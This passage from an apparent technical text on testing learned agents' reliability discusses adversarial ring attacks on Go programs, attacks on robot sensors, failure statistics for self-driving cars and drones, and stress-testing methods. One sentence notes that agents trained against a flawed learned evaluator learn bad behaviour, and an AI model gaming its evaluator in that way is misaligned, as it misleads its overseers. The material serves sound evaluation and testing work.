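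*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded ring-attack games, this design reduced the measured probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But the attacks were recorded, so they were not adapted to the new network. KataGo's December 2023 network had also resisted the old attack before a retrained adversary beat it.

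In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, seemingly foolish moves, even after giving the program nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his remarks. They are much weaker evidence than a series of recorded games against a named version of a program would be.

### When a losing position makes an agent unreliable

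The existence of a losing input is grounds for calling the agent unreliable only if there is reason to think that the input's probability in use, P(x) in the failure-probability formula, is large enough to matter.

How much the ring attack raises a Go program's loss rate depends on how many of its opponents use it. Suppose a share q of a Go server's members use the attack and win 90% of their games with it. The attack then adds about 0.9 × q to the program's loss rate. If one member in 1,000 uses it, that is 0.09%, and if one in ten does, it is 9%. This share can change quickly. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their work. After they published the attack, anyone could learn it from a video, which changed the operational profile of the existing networks without any change to the networks themselves.

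A learned system's weaknesses can matter even if nobody intends to attack it. Gleave and colleagues discuss AI systems trained to earn high scores from a second learned system that evaluates their behaviour. If the second system gives high scores to some kinds of bad behaviour, training will tend to produce that behaviour.

Very heavy use can have a similar effect. KataGo's public training run has produced about 106 million games, so a position that arises by chance once in 100,000 games would have arisen about 1,000 times. With millions of users, someone is also likely to try strange things out of curiosity, and a trick that works can spread.

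The inference is much weaker when nobody seeks the input and chance rarely produces it. Suppose a search program finds that a delivery drone crashes if the wind takes the least favourable of ten possible strengths at 20 successive moments. If the strengths are independent and equally likely, this happens on average once in 10²⁰ landings. A fleet that makes 200,000 landings a day would average one such crash in more than a trillion years. The search result alone doesn't show that the drone is too dangerous to use, though the crash still deserves a closer look because real gusts are not independent and many similar sequences might also cause a crash.

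In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) compared random failures with failures chosen by an adversary. He trained agents by self-play, mostly in simplified poker, and then removed some of their legal actions, much as a broken motor limits what a robot can do. In the largest poker game, agents lost 0.09 units per hand with all their actions available, 0.63 when actions were removed at random, and 3.00 when a trained adversary chose which ones to remove, about 4.8 times the loss from random removal.

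The adversary did more damage than random removal because it chose which situations to disrupt, not because it disrupted more of them. When Kujur had adversarial and random removals affect the same number of situations in a smaller poker game, agents still lost 2.24 times as much to the adversary. In a game of collecting resources on a grid, the adversary did only 1.4 times as much damage as random removal. Because this ratio differs between games, a tester can't use a fixed factor to estimate ordinary damage from worst-case damage. Random removals also did substantial harm, so dismissing the adversary's results as unrealistic would miss a real problem.

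Another argument for taking adversarial failures seriously in ordinary use comes from Gleave and colleagues, who see the ring attack as a sign that capable systems can learn poor substitutes for the concepts they need. These substitutes may fail unpredictably when conditions change. A policy that judges groups of stones by a faulty shortcut will have trouble whenever rings become common, for whatever reason. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how common rings will become. The Go results also don't establish how often other kinds of agent have such faults. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a favourable case for defence, because the programs are far stronger than people and the attacker has only a limited set of legal moves.

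### What a failed search for attacks proves

A failed search for attacks can easily make a program seem more reliable than it is. Wang and colleagues tried several simple, scripted attacks on the patched KataGo, and none worked well. The same program, playing without tree search, then lost all 1,048 of its games to the ring adversary.

In the nine-round experiment, too, weak adversaries could have made the system look more robust than it was. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against, but the ninth-round adversary beat all of those versions, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had become stuck during training. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, which would also have suggested robustness if it had been the only adversary tested.

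A failed search can still be useful evidence if it would probably have found a weakness that existed. Suppose an assessor initially gives a 50% chance to a serious weakness, and the search would find such a weakness 80% of the time. After a failed search, the probability of a weakness is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If an agent has a 50% chance of having a weakness, and a search would find that weakness only 20% of the time, a failed search lowers the probability only to 44%. Testers can partly gauge a search method's success rate by trying it on agents with known weaknesses, but a method that works on an undefended agent may do worse on a defended one. The result also depends on the adversary's training settings.

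Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, used six methods to train agents on simulated robots, then attacked the agents by altering their sensor readings within fixed limits. In one comparison, they trained 432 attackers with different settings against each method's agents and picked out the strongest 5%. The settings of these strongest attackers overlapped little from one method to another. A tester who reuses the attack settings that worked best against an earlier agent can therefore overestimate a new agent's robustness.

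### Measuring the worst results across many attacks

Andam and colleagues used 2,328 trained attackers per agent in their full evaluation, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work. Testers need a way to summarise so many results. The table shows the rewards for a simulated running robot without an attack and against the most damaging attacker. Advis is the paper's own training method.

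| Training method | Reward without attack | Reward under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 343 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 |

The four methods with the highest rewards without an attack rank in exactly the reverse order under the worst attack. The worst-case figures are probably a little too favourable, because the researchers used the same attackers to choose each method's final settings.

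The average reward across attackers can also hide severe failures. Suppose agent A earns 4,000 against 97 of 100 attackers and 0 against the other three, while agent B earns 3,500 against all of them. A has the higher mean (3,880) and median (4,000), but its minimum is 0, compared with 3,500 for B.

The minimum depends on a single attacker, so Andam and colleagues also report the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The CVaR at level α is the average reward against the most damaging fraction α of attackers. For agent A, the CVaR at 5% is the average of three zeros and two rewards of 4,000, which is 1,600. At 25% it is 3,520, slightly above B's 3,500. Which agent looks more robust can therefore depend on α. This also happened with a simulated walking robot, where Advis did better than SA-Reg when α was 2% or less and worse when it was higher. Andam and colleagues recommend a small α for safety-critical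 uses, where rare failures are unacceptable.

This CVaR gives every attacker the same weight, however likely its attack is in practice, so it is not a failure probability even when α is small. If testers added 100 attackers against which A still earned 4,000, A's CVaR at 5% would rise from 1,600 to 2,800 although A had not changed. Its minimum would remain at zero. To estimate how often A fails in use, the testers would have to weight each attack by its probability in the operational profile.

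## How much failure-free testing a reliability claim needs

An agent that never fails in a test drawn from its operational profile may still have a failure probability above zero. A short formula gives the highest failure probability compatible with that result.

### The failure-free trial formula

Suppose a company wants to claim that its agent's failure probability is below p per trial. An agent whose failure probability is exactly p doesn't satisfy the claim, but it will still complete n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Worse agents will do so less often. The tester makes n large enough to bring this probability down to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C for n gives

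n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. The company needs about 0.7/p clean trials for 50% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%.

The formula can also be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of failure-free trials. If a player wins a match 5–0, the upper limit on their probability of losing a game, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. A player who loses 45% of games would win five in a row about one time in 20.

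To claim that a delivery drone crashes on fewer than one landing in a million, a company needs about three million landings without a crash. A test fleet of 100 drones, each landing 20 times a day, would take just over four years to make that many.

The company can still support the claim after a crash if it decided before testing how many failures to allow and planned a longer test to match. At 95% confidence, it needs about 4.7/p trials if it allows one failure and 6.3/p if it allows two. A company that plans three million landings, sees one crash and only then extends the test to 4.7 million would pass an unacceptable drone up to 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

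Agents that are safer than the target requires can also fail the test. A drone that crashes half as often as the target allows has only a 22% chance of completing three million clean landings. One that crashes a tenth as often as the target allows has a 74% chance.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level describes how the test performs over many uses. If a company tested many agents that crash on average once in a million landings, about 5% of them would each get through three million landings without a crash.

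An agent that passes a test at 95% confidence does not necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the target. A company might test 200 policies, of which 190 crash once in a million landings and ten never crash. All ten good policies would pass, but so would about ten (5%) of the bad ones, so roughly half of the policies that pass would not meet the target. Calculating the chance that a particular policy meets it requires prior confidence, the probability that the assessor gave to the claim before the test.

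### Targets for life-critical systems

Engineers have traditionally required life-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, to have a failure probability of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how much testing these targets require. They call a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour ultrareliability, and one between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ per hour moderate reliability.

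A system that fails on one in a billion ten-hour flights runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before its first failure. That is 1.14 million years for a single copy, 114,000 years for ten copies running at once, and 114 years for 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this, testers need about three times the average wait without any failure, or 3.4 million years for one copy.

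Moderate targets are much easier to test. To show that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 hours, testers need 30,000 hours without a failure, which 100 copies running in parallel would complete in under two weeks. In an accurate simulator, the copies cost even less and can run faster than real time.

### Why past repairs don't shorten the test

Developers usually find a failure, repair its cause and test again. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rates after successive repairs and uses it to predict the rate after the next repair. If the predictions were trustworthy, developers could skip most of the final test.

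Butler and Finelli tried this approach on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. A flight controller that processes ten inputs a second receives 360,000 during a ten-hour flight, so a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight allows about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the curve, the program would reach this level after 23 repairs.

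Developers have to observe a bug before they can repair it. Each remaining bug takes about four times as long to appear as the last one, and the 23rd would take 340,000 years. The corresponding figures for the six programs range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve holds for failure rates more than 11 orders of magnitude below any that the experiment measured.

The method seems even less promising for learned agents. Repairing an agent usually means training it further, which changes much of the network and can cause new failures. A repair also doesn't always remove the whole fault. For example, new versions of the ring attack beat KataGo's retrained networks.

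Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make decisions slowly but are quick to test. The table gives the average test time before the first failure, assuming a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission and a tenth of a second per test.

| Rate of decisions in use | Average test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
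| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

An agent that sets a reservoir's outflow once a day might therefore be testable, especially if 100 computers share the work. But slow systems often take longer to compute each answer, and someone or something must also check whether it is right. The exception doesn't help with a flight controller, because engineers can't reduce how often an aircraft needs decisions.

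### How many miles would match human drivers

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free trial formula to self-driving cars. Crashes killed 32,719 people on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for vehicle components, the distance would fall to about 64 million miles.

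Since real cars will eventually be in fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure the death rate. An estimate based on x deaths has a relative margin of error of about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence. A margin of 20% therefore requires about 96 deaths, which would occur in 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The same fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

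Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so the distances are much shorter. The table applies both formulas to the human rates in the report.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without this outcome | Miles to measure the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

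At 25 miles per hour, human drivers' death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Butler and Finelli's strictest target, 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Matching human drivers is about 2,700 times less demanding, but a small fleet still could not complete the test before release.

One of critics' several objections to the calculation is that it counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, although a single crash can kill several people. In 2015, 35,091 people died in 32,166 fatal crashes in the United States. Counting fatal crashes would lower the human rate, so the cars would have to drive about 9% further.

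A more important criticism is that crashes of different severity are related. A car that seldom injures anyone probably seldom kills anyone, so its injury record gives some indication of its death rate long before it has driven 275 million miles. This is reasonable, but only if the agent has much the same kinds of crashes as human drivers. An agent that prevents nearly all minor collisions but makes a rare, severe mistake at high speed would look much safer judged by its injury rate than by its death rate.

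Critics also point out that a developer can correct a fault in every car at once, or ground the whole fleet after a crash, so the failure rate should fall over time. These measures can limit the harm from a fault after someone has found it, but they don't establish the failure rate of the corrected software, which is the difficulty Butler and Finelli describe. However, if the cars are in fact safer than human drivers, a long wait for proof leads to deaths that the cars would have prevented.

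### The road record of driverless fleets

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board, according to figures Waymo (2026) published in September. That is about the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their calculation requires that no one is killed over that distance.

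Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. The table gives the rates per million miles and the expected and actual numbers of crashes implied by Waymo's percentages.

| Outcome | Human rate | Waymo's rate | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 58 | about 3 |
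| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 437 | about 80 |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 1,024 | about 183 |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. But the reduction varies widely between kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. Airbags deployed in nine head-on crashes, compared with 13 expected, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the mix of crashes differs so much from that of human drivers, an 82% reduction in injuries doesn't imply the same reduction in deaths.

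The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports on crashes of highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They excluded 78% of the crashes as too minor. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

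Fifty million miles were too few to settle many narrower questions. Waymo's cars had three such crashes with cyclists, so their rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high. The difference is clear in Waymo's larger data set, where nine crashes injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

It is not yet known whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a Waymo car in the period they studied. They would have expected about 1.1 at the human rate, so a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would still have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

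At least two people have since died in crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car. In January 2025, a car going about 95 miles per hour ran into several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then struck him.

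At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, about six fatal crashes would be expected in 271 million miles. If only two occurred, the chance of so few at the human rate would be about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. If the count missed one, the chance would be about 15%. The comparison is rough because the human rate comes from earlier years and a different mix of cities. It also excludes an August 2026 crash in Dallas, after the data end, in which a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)).

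Waymo drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, covering 8.8 billion miles would take about 43 years, although the fleet is growing.

Other companies provide much less evidence. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but Understanding AI reports that the Chinese government does not release crash data. In the United States, Zoox, Tesla and May Mobility have much smaller services, and Tesla redacts most of the important details in its crash reports. US law doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so nobody outside these companies can reliably calculate their crash rates.

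### Disputes over the human benchmark

Companies must report even minor collisions of driverless cars, but human drivers often don't report theirs. US officials estimate that about 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

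Location makes a bigger difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% by its own method and about 76% by theirs. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35%. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that this figure may simply reflect inconsistent reporting.

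The benchmark can also change even if people drive the same way. In Waymo's figures through March 2026, the human injury rate for San Francisco was 7.25 per million miles, 8% higher than in the June figures.

People also disagree about which human drivers to use as the standard. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than the average doesn't by itself make a driverless car safe. Streetsblog USA calls the human standard "way too low". Waymo replies that it uses the average for a different purpose, to measure how its cars change the present number of crashes. It has also tested its software against a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but no one knows how many miles such people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their actual crash rate.

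Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no passengers to injure, so some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats rather than better driving. Empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by the same 82%.

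### When the formula's assumptions fail

The failure-free trial formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the agent doesn't change between them, and that the test conditions match those in which people will use it. Real tests depart from these assumptions in several ways.

The failure rate may change over time. If it differs between calm and windy days, a test that includes both in the right proportions can still estimate the overall rate. That estimate becomes unreliable if the mix shifts after the test, as it did when Go players learned the ring attack. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure rate depends on how long a mission has lasted, testers must estimate it for each stage, which takes even more testing. Even a long record may not reveal whether the rate has changed. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024,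 but the 2023 figure is based on only 16 crashes, so the drop could be due to chance.

Trials may also be dependent. If drones crash only in a certain kind of storm, three million landings on 50 fair days are weak evidence of reliability. For failures that depend on the day's weather, the test contains only 50 trials, and 50 days without such a storm are compatible with storms of that kind on up to 5.8% of days. Software can also cause failures to cluster. In April 2026, Apollo Go's service in Wuhan appeared to shut down suddenly, and its cars stopped across the city, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. A million miles driven by cars that share one control service can therefore provide much less evidence about such an event than a million independent miles.

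Waymo's 271 million miles also come from many versions of its software. Waymo defends combining them because splitting the data would make the comparisons less precise, and because safety researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology. Pooling is sensible for measuring the fleet's past effect, but it gives weaker evidence about the latest version. If a new version drove ten million miles without a serious injury, a fleet with the human rate of 0.21 per million miles would have about a 12% chance of doing the same, so this result alone couldn't show at 95% confidence that the new version is safer than people. Using evidence from earlier versions to support the new one requires an argument that the update didn't make it less safe.

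Finally, the test must represent actual use. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, in cities that get little snow, and it can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new cities or other companies.

A car can also end up somewhere the test doesn't cover. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it covers only crashes on surface streets in which something touched the Waymo car.

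## Searching for failures and estimating their probability in simulation

In a simulator, testers can choose the weather, the traffic and the agent's starting position, so they don't have to wait for dangerous situations to arise by chance. Concentrating on dangerous situations speeds up failure search, which looks for any situation in which the agent fails, and risk estimation, which measures how often it fails in use. In risk estimation, testers must then correct the result, because the agent fails far more often in the test than in use.

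### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard way to make this correction. If testers draw situations from a distribution Q(x) instead of the operational profile P(x), they can multiply and divide each term of the failure-probability formula, P(x) × F(x), by Q(x):

failure probability = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × F(x)

A test of situation x has weight P(x)/Q(x). Testers draw n situations from Q, add up the weights of the tests in which the agent failed, and divide by n. On average, this estimate equals the true failure probability, provided that Q gives some probability to every situation in which the agent could fail in use.

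Suppose a self-driving van meets ice in one episode out of 1,000. It fails in one icy episode out of 100 and never without ice, so its failure probability is 1 in 100,000. If testers put ice in half of the test episodes, the van fails about once every 200 episodes. To correct for the extra ice, they multiply each failure by a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and 0.002/200 is again 1 in 100,000. To estimate this probability with a relative standard error of about 10%, testers need to see about 100 failures, which takes ten million ordinary episodes but only 20,000 with the extra ice.

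Suppose glare from a low sun also blinds the van's cameras in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, never at the same time as ice, and the van fails in half of those episodes. Glare then adds 5 failures per 100,000 episodes, for a total of 6. If the testers' settings never produce glare, they will still estimate about 1 failure per 100,000, a sixth of the true rate, however many tests they run.

Including glare at its natural frequency makes the estimate correct on average, but a single estimate is rarely close to the true probability. If 10,000 of the 20,000 tests are ordinary ice-free episodes, about one of them will have glare. There is a 61% chance that no glare failure occurs, in which case the estimate is again near 1 in 100,000. If one occurs, its weight is about 2, a thousand times that of a failure on ice, and the estimate rises to about 11 in 100,000.

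Testers who know about both hazards can give each a third of the tests:

| Condition | Share of use | Chance of failure | Failures per 100,000 episodes of use | Share of tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.003 |
| Glare | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 5 | 1/3 | 0.0003 |
| Neither | 99.89% | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | about 3 |

The best way to divide tests between ice and glare depends on whether testers want to estimate the failure probability or find a failure. Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when testers choose each situation in proportion to P(x) × √F(x). For the van, that means 59% of tests on ice and 41% in glare, although glare causes five-sixths of the failures. Testing only in glare finds a failure fastest, in two episodes on average, but gives no information about ice.

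### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

The van's testers had a list of hazards. For most learned agents nobody has one, and a reliable agent fails too rarely for testers to learn its weak points from its own failures. Uesato and colleagues got around this by learning from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. They tested agents that drove a simulated racing car, where a failure was a collision with a wall, and agents that kept a simulated humanoid standing, where a failure was a fall. The method has four steps:

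1. While training the agent, record how each episode started, how far training had progressed, how much random variation the algorithm added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict the chance of failure.
3. To find a failure, draw many starting conditions (10,000 poses for the humanoid, 1,000 tracks for the car), run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeat until it fails.
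4. To estimate the failure probability, draw starting conditions from the ordinary distribution and keep each one with a probability that rises with its predicted chance of failure. Run the agent from those, and weight the failures to correct for the selection.

Screening thousands of starting conditions is worthwhile because a prediction takes almost no compute compared with running the agent. The estimate is right on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as the predictor never completely rules out a dangerous situation. Its errors then only make the estimate more variable.

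The table gives the number of episodes each task took. The search figures are medians over five agents. Risk estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true value in 95% of repetitions.

| Task | Agent | Ordinary testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure probability | Car | 11,000 | 750 |
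| Estimate the failure probability | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Training the humanoid took just under 300,000 episodes. A developer who then ran the same number of ordinary test episodes would still have had about a 7% chance of seeing no falls. Using the predictor cut the computing time for the search from 77 hours to about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

For the humanoid, the predictor sped up the search about 3,100-fold but risk estimation only 34-fold. A search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion. The estimates are credible because Uesato and colleagues compared them with 20 million ordinary episodes for the humanoid and five million for the car.

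They also tried a simpler search that restarted the agent from the situations in which it had failed during training. This took about 10,000 episodes for a typical humanoid agent. One of the five agents no longer failed in any of those situations, although it could still fall in others.

Another experiment compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. After a total of 500,000 ordinary episodes, 36 versions had never failed, so a developer using only those results would have had to choose among the 36 at random. Using the predictor-based estimates, a developer could soon rule out the weak versions and choose one that fell less than a third as often as a randomly chosen one. The choice mattered because reliability did not improve steadily during training, and the last version was not the safest.

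This approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar ways. In the ideal case, the chance of failure is the difficulty of the situation multiplied by the weakness of the agent. A hard starting pose is then hard for every version, though the strong version falls less often. The predictor can learn from weak versions which poses are hard, and an error in the strong version's overall failure rate does not affect the weights, because a constant factor cancels out.

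But a humanoid might learn late in training to recover its balance with a long step, and then occasionally trip over its own foot. No earlier version would have fallen that way, so the predictor could rate the poses that lead to the fall as safe. Uesato and colleagues accept that their method is insufficient for such failures and suggest running ordinary tests alongside it, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Because their predictor learned from weaker agents, it tended to overestimate the danger, which wastes tests but doesn't hide failures. The assumption that earlier versions fail in similar ways held well enough on two simulated tasks, which is limited evidence for other tasks.

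### Adaptive stress testing

The predictor chooses only how an episode starts, but many failures depend on a series of events during the episode. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents a method for finding the most likely series of events that ends in a failure. The method trains a second reinforcement-learning agent as the tester, which chooses a disturbance at each moment, such as a gust, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next step. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the system under test respond, and returns the disturbance's probability and whether a failure has occurred.

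For each disturbance, the tester receives a reward equal to the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely series of disturbances that causes a failure has the highest total reward. For example, if either would make a drone crash, three moderate gusts with a probability of 1 in 10 each would earn a higher total than one violent gust with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

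Lee used the method to find likely mid-air near-collisions between aircraft using a prototype collision-avoidance system. A second form of the method looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. Developers could use it after an update to check whether the new version performs worse in any situation.

The two parts of the reward can conflict. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a tester rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never find a failure. Engineers usually add a hint, such as a penalty that grows with the distance between the car and the pedestrian, but a useful one is not always available. Koren and Kochenderfer replaced the learning method with Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising earlier states and explores from there. It found pedestrian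 collisions in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods found none without a hint.

Until recently, researchers had tried these searches mostly on simple driving programs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied them to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple driver model crashed in 40.1% of ordinary simulations. The commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 ordinary simulations, which took 26 hours to run.

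Adaptive stress testing then made the commercial planner crash in 94.6% of 300 episodes. The crashes were very similar, and most required very unlikely errors. The researchers also trained a diffusion model, a network that generates examples by gradually removing noise from random data, to produce dangerous error patterns. These patterns caused only nine crashes in 300 episodes, but the crashes were more varied and far more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck's brakes could not have prevented the crash, so only five were the planner's fault.

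The 94.6% rate measures how well the search worked, and none of these percentages is the truck's probability of failure. The 2,000 ordinary episodes give an upper limit of 0.15% on that probability at 95% confidence, but only for this scenario and this model of position errors. Warner and colleagues deliberately made the errors large, with a standard deviation of two metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, and argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. But their model treats the errors at successive moments as independent, so it hardly ever produces an error that stays the same for several seconds.

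Researchers often judge a search by how many crashes it finds. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that they seldom examine whether those crashes are useful for retraining the agent or predicting danger during use. Many nearly identical crashes may be less useful to an engineer than a few different ones.

### The cross-entropy method and splitting

Two older techniques estimate the failure probability by working towards failure in stages. Both need a score for how close each episode came to failing, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle.

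The cross-entropy method repeatedly improves the test distribution Q. To test a delivery drone, an engineer might simulate 1,000 wind patterns and keep the 100 that brought the drone closest to crashing. She fits a new distribution to those 100, draws the next 1,000 patterns from it, and repeats this until crashes are common. She then uses the final distribution for importance sampling.

If the simulator reports only whether the drone crashed, the first 1,000 patterns will probably all have the same score, and the method will have no basis for choosing among them. Uesato and colleagues did not use the method on their humanoid for this reason. They say it would have needed far more than 300,000 episodes. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the method's estimates also become less stable when failures occur in several separate regions.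 If most of the 100 selected patterns have gusts from the left, for example, the fitted distribution may no longer include gusts from the right.

Splitting keeps the test distribution unchanged and copies episodes that come close to failure. Suppose a drone comes within ten metres of an obstacle in one flight out of ten, within five metres in a tenth of those, and so on through six levels, the last of which is a collision. The collision probability is then (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. The engineer starts 1,000 flights, keeps those that reach the first level, copies them until she has 1,000 again, and continues each copy with new random events. If the copies behave independently, six rounds give a relative standard error of about 23%. Ordinary testing would need more than 18 million flights for the same precision.

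The technique works well when danger builds up gradually, the simulator can save and resume an episode, and enough chance events happen after copying to make the copies diverge. It would work badly for the van and its glare. If the simulator fixes the sun's position at the start, copying an episode without glare cannot introduce it, and there is a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 episodes contains glare. A related technique, subset simulation, makes small changes to the selected starting conditions, but small changes may not lead from an icy morning to a low sun either.

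*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* (2021) warns that general-purpose techniques like these can seriously underestimate the probability of rare failures when nobody can analyse the system's internal workings. Newer versions handle separate failure regions better. The method in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of several distributions, and it accurately estimated probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 in numerical examples. The strictest aviation targets are at least 100 times lower than the smallest of these probabilities.

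### Accelerated driving tests

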